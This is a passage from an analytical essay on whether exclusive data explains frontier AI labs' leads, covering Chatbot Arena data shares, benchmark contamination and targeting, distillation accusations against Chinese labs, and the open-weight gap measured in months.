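If model A is twice as strong as model B, it should win two-thirds of their contests. Besides ranking models, the site can give labs data on what users ask. A lab that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt sent to that model.

### Who got the Arena's data

Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, which was 68 times as much as leading academic and non-profit groups such as Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI. Each prompt goes to two models, so the same prompt can count toward two labs' shares.

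Several practices widened the gap:

- The site showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka.
- Companies could test several unreleased versions at once and collect prompts through each. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.
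- A company that hosted its own model saw all of that model's prompts. One whose model ran on someone else's servers could ask for only 20% of the data.

Old prompts are useful because people send some of them again. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were sent again word for word in January. Counting close paraphrases raises this to 9%.

### What training on Arena data did

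Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters in three separate runs, each using about 166,000 examples (1,300 steps of 128). The runs differed only in how many examples came from Arena contests. The rest came from Cohere's usual mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the answers. They used MMLU to check other abilities.

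| Share of training examples from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. By the formula above, the model's strength rose from about 0.31 times Llama's to the same level. If human voters agreed with GPT-4o, that would be a gain of roughly 200 points on the usual Elo scale. The model's MMLU score fell slightly.

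This is strong evidence that relevant data can change a ranking without more compute. The change can also take little effort, since the team did not try to find the best mixture or training settings. A lab with more Arena data could presumably gain more, or use the prompts as models for synthetic ones.

The evidence that nothing else improved is weaker. A short round of fine-tuning seldom changes scores much on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A model could have become better at following instructions or explaining its answers without scoring higher on it. Singh and colleagues also trained only one model on each mixture, so a difference of one or two points on MMLU may be noise. The experiment shows that a model can improve on one kind of prompt without improving on exams, but it doesn't show that the model improved only at pleasing Arena users.

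The experiment is limited evidence about the rankings of frontier labs because it involved only fine-tuning a small model, while OpenAI and Anthropic train much larger models on many kinds of tasks. No one outside those companies knows how much Arena data they used, or whether they used it for training at all.

### The operators' reply and later changes

The site's operators, then called LMArena, correctly objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a 112% gain on ArenaHard is not a 112% gain on the Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had already defended using ArenaHard on the grounds that its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts.

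The operators also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, while the 40.9% figure also includes open-weight models such as Llama.

The two sides disagreed most about private testing. If a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, luck alone will raise the result. Cohere entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena answered that both scores were within the expected margin of error. Even so, a company that can choose to publish the higher score gains 17 points over the lower one.

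Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from choosing among many versions of a model. They report about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena said these estimates depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. It also said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere.

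Arena has since changed some of its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, describes a newly released model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes. The site now publishes a list of the models it has retired, and at least one of the two models in every contest must be public. Companies may still test several private versions, and Arena still gives them conversation data from those tests to help them improve their models. The new rules therefore do more to reduce the benefit of a lucky score than to equalize access to data.

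### How data raises rank without raising ability

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and 100 of them leaked. A model that would solve 60% of the questions without the leak answers all 100 leaked questions and 240 of the other 400 correctly, for a score of 68%. It ranks above a better model that saw none of the questions in training and scored 65%.

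A lab can target a benchmark without leaked questions by studying what kinds of answers score well, then making similar training examples or picking the version of its model that scores best. Meta did something close to this with Llama 4. It entered an experimental version in Chatbot Arena that ranked second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The public version gave shorter answers without the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised "to optimize for human preference".

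Targeting is harder to judge than contamination because it can produce real skill. If a lab trains its model on thousands of realistic accounting tasks, the model's score on an accounting benchmark may rise because it has learned accounting. The improvement is misleading if it depends on features that appear only in the test, such as a particular format, a predictable grader or voters who like long answers. Testing the model on new tasks from the same profession would show whether it had learned the skill or only those features.

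Cybersecurity may offer an example of the problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. It scored 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical flaws, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze. Descriptions of old flaws are widely available online, so Astra may have memorized some of the answers. But the newer flaws may also be harder, so a fair comparison would need old and new flaws of equal difficulty.

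### Results on unfamiliar tests

Test makers have responded by keeping more of their questions private. On 4 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its overall index, giving more weight to its private tests and dropping GPQA Diamond, on which models had reached the limit. It also added a private test of office projects that run for several weeks and involve thousands of files. Astra was five points behind Fable 5.1 on the index on 3 September, but the two were tied by 9 September. The revision is the most likely reason. If so, relying more on private tests helped OpenAI's position rather than showing that it came from test preparation. However, Artificial Analysis changed its grading system at the same time, which may explain some of the shift.

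Private tests are not always independent of the labs' training data. The revision also added a long-document reading test made by Surge AI, which sells training data and environments to labs. A lab that buys from Surge could train on tasks in a similar style without seeing the test.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, which labs had little reason to prepare for. The tasks included designing graphics, drafting short reports and planning research, and each model had one attempt at each task with no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that Fable 5.1 and Astra, which led the public rankings in September, performed about equally well. Closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with that. Every model fell short on tasks that needed broader judgment. Hong (2026) repeated the test in November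 and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that still no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Games allow a more controlled comparison. *Slay the Spire*, a card-based strategy game, is nearly ten years old, so models may have read many guides to it. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel is easier at that setting, so the higher win rate does not mean that Astra plays it better. But a model that relied only on old guides should have done badly at a new game.

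ARC-AGI-3 goes further by giving models unfamiliar games with no instructions. When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1%, as Buntz (2026) reported in Research & Development World. Claude Opus 5 later took first place by a wide margin, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports. Astra then reached 62.7%, and 99.9% when OpenAI used its own software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves. Both scores came from the same model, so neither training data nor training compute can explain the extra 37 points.

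OpenAI and Anthropic thus stay near the top on many tests that they had little chance to prepare for, so their lead over other labs is unlikely to come mainly from contamination. Their order varies by test. A data advantage that generalises well could explain their results, but better methods or more reinforcement learning could explain them equally well.

Epoch AI has proposed a test that could help separate these explanations. Researchers would build an uncontaminated benchmark for an unusual skill and check whether scores follow the general ranking. If they do, general ability probably matters more than subject-specific data. If a lab's position changes sharply, its usual rank may depend on what it trained its models to do. Choosing the skill is difficult because outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure that any skill is rare in it.

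## What happens when rivals obtain the data

If exclusive data puts one lab ahead, its lead should shrink when competitors get the same data. The flow of data from American labs to Chinese ones is close to a natural experiment on this. Rivals mainly get the data by training on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation, or by buying the same RL environments and datasets as the leader, later and often at a lower price.

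Even if data explained the whole lead, the gap might never close. Suppose the leader buys new environments every month, suppliers sell each one to other labs six months later, and those labs need two months to train on it. A rival would eventually get every environment but always be eight months behind. A steady gap is therefore compatible with the data explanation if it is about equal to the time the data takes to spread.

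### How distillation works

In the original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, developers train a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. In ordinary pretraining on the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the student learns only that the token after "is" was "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 2%, so the student also learns that other cities are plausible and that Sydney is the most likely mistake. The student gets more information from each token and so needs less training.

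DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute and 40% fewer parameters, according to Epoch AI. Its developers had full access to BERT, but a company that uses a rival's model over the internet normally sees only the model's text output. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that people now use "distillation" to mean training on synthetic data from someone else's model.

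Text alone can still save a lot of compute, because reinforcement learning works only on problems that the model sometimes solves. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts then includes a success only 1.6% of the time, and the compute used on the other groups is wasted. If training on a stronger model's worked solutions raises the success rate to 25%, the model can learn from about 99% of groups, because they include both successes and failures.

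Developers can also reuse the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was reusing the result of one expensive query many times, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. They warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

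A lab that cannot buy enough chips can use a rival's compute by collecting answers from the rival's model. Lambert thinks getting access to a banned model is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips.

### What a stronger model's answers leave out

Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that distillation is used mainly in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers before reinforcement learning begins. These datasets have had around a million prompts. Good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers, especially if each prompt needs an environment for later training. A lab distilling another company's model also needs that model's reasoning, which American companies usually hide, so the lab has to find a way to extract it.

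A lab that obtains a rival's data still has to do its own reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts and another model's attempts cannot replace them. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute at this stage. As labs do more reinforcement learning, distillation should therefore account for less of the final result. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher. Switching to stronger teachers did not easily improve the recipes for two leading open datasets.

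Lambert expects distillation to help most when a lab moves into a new subject. For example, American labs are far ahead on CritPt, a physics benchmark. A rival could collect physics problems, have a frontier model answer them, and train its own model on the answers to get started.

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs. Lambert guessed that each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give these totals:

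| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 130 to 325 billion |

The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens, so the Moonshot and MiniMax collections were large enough to matter. Lambert thought DeepSeek's collection was too small to noticeably affect its next model.

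The NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) made broader accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work and said it had made development faster and cheaper. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

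The agencies inferred the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is good evidence that the companies wanted the data, but not of how much their models learned from it. DeepSeek allegedly distilled Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train V3 and R1, but those three came out after V3 and R1 and could only have helped with later versions.

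The agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 has a similar problem. When a White House official made much the same accusation in July, Moonshot's Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Epoch AI dates Fable 5 to June, which allows a little more time, but still not enough for Fable to have influenced K3's pretraining, which takes months. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in a short final round of fine-tuning. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect.

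Chinese officials rejected the September accusations. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

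In July, China's Ministry of Commerce had also pointed to the very short time between American and Chinese releases, and claimed that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In at least one clear example, the American company Thinking Machines used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

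### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling distillation only part of the reason.

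The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. But a distilled model can surpass the model it learned from if its developers also improve other parts of its training. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus.

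Kimi K3 is the best evidence that Chinese labs do much more than copy. Lambert's *Kimi K3*, in Interconnects, describes how Moonshot changed the way the network handles long inputs and divided it into 896 "experts", of which it uses 16 at a time. Moonshot says that these changes, together with better training and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2. Lambert concludes that distillation contributed little at most. The 2.5-fold figure doesn't prove his conclusion, because it includes improvements in data, and some of that data could have come from other models.

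Cutting off access would be a more direct test. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who accused Moonshot in July, suggested in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at blocking distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). But Beren Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, doubts that losing frontier outputs would slow Chinese labs much, though he considers them very useful for starting reasoning training. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, mostly for independent labs, since companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

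The agencies have advised American labs to detect suspected distillation and subtly alter the answers. If that works and Chinese progress slows, the case that distillation contributes to that progress will be stronger. But Washington announced further chip restrictions in November, so a slowdown could also come from a lack of compute.

### Environments sold a second time

Lambert considers the focus on distillation a blind spot because it ignores the RL environments that current training depends on. A few leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments and datasets, and labs close behind them, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount unless the first buyer paid extra for exclusive rights.

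On this account, Chinese labs can keep up wherever a supplier can build an environment that resembles a popular benchmark. Lambert expects them to have more trouble in professional fields such as law, where less of the data is public. In April 2026 open-weight models were far behind on unusual tests such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2. They also handled long inputs less reliably, and users had to restart long agent sessions more often.

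It is unclear how much data Chinese labs were buying at that time. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand recall visiting Chinese labs in April and being surprised at how little outside data they seemed to use. By July they were hearing about new Chinese data companies and labs that wanted to buy. Brand did not fully trust what the labs had told them, and Forbes's estimate of the labs' spending with American data firms suggests that they had understated how much they were buying. Neither Brand nor Lambert knows how much the purchases helped. If large-scale buying began only in mid-2026, it can't explain much of the earlier catch-up.

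### The gap in months

One 2026 analysis measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the months from when a closed model first passed each threshold to when an open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The analysis dated each gap by the open-weight model's release and drew a smoothed trend through about 110 gaps.

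By spring 2026 the gap was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, so public benchmarks understated it by almost a factor of two. On both, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and then grew. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gave nearly the same results from mid-2024 on.

The authors suggest that makers of open-weight models train more for public tests or do less to keep test questions out of their data. But the public and private tests also cover different skills. All three reasoning tests were private, so part of the difference may come from open-weight models being weaker at reasoning.

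Several other problems could make the private gap look too large:

- OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, and closed models' developers may have seen ARC-AGI tasks when testers sent them to their servers. Either could have raised closed models' scores.
- Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to protect private questions, and faults there can lower the scores.
- Most of the benchmarks include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold early by luck.

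The authors suspect, however, that the gap is larger in real work, because developers also train on tasks that resemble private tests. When a benchmark had not tested every important model, the authors had to decide which comparisons were fair. They used Claude Opus 4.7 for most of these decisions and overruled it in several cases.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July. It came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, and Lambert revised the estimated gap:

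| Estimate | Gap |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks, spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks, spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Lambert's range before Kimi K3 | 6 to 9 months |
| Lambert's range after Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 months |

Lambert's ranges are judgments based on popular leaderboards, so they don't show that the gap on private tests shrank from 8–10 months to 3–5 months. Dubach (2026) notes in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* that Moonshot itself said K3 trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Brand found that K3 wrote simpler, more readable code than OpenAI's models but missed unusual cases that they caught. In September, open-weight models still struggled with well-defined tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and by November the best closed models had also improved.

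### What did not spread

A shortage of compute could account for the whole gap. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, as the lower estimate of software progress implies, it grows by a factor of 15^0.75, or about 8, in nine months. A lab with equally good methods and data but an eighth of the leader's training compute would then be nine months behind. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, a nine-month gap corresponds to a 19-fold difference in training compute. A four-month gap corresponds to a difference of only 2.5-fold at the lower growth rate and 4-fold at the higher one.

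Outsiders don't know how much training compute Chinese labs have. Lambert found that Moonshot's researchers were shocked that an average OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips. But Chinese labs have had fewer customers to serve, so they can use more of their compute for training. Lambert and Brand believe that these labs gained a lot of compute before K3, partly by getting around export controls. K3's success therefore followed an increase in compute and possibly in purchased data, and is not evidence of which mattered more.

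Methods spread too. K3's new way of handling long inputs builds on public academic research from late 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that labs with the most compute produced many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, and its author doubts that labs with less compute will find new ones faster. Followers can copy the leaders' published methods, but may need months to work out the secret ones.

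But more compute does not guarantee a higher rank. In July, Lambert placed Moonshot third among all labs, ahead of Google and Meta, which have far more money and enormous amounts of platform data. The list may have understated Google's abilities, because its entry was one of its smaller Flash models.

The data least likely to have spread includes exclusive environments, customers' coding sessions and records of a lab's own research. If this data explains the remaining gap, open-weight models should be furthest behind in the subjects it covers and much closer where rivals can buy or distil good training material. The analysis of 17 benchmarks had too little data to compare subjects reliably, and none of its benchmarks focused on accounting, law or healthcare.
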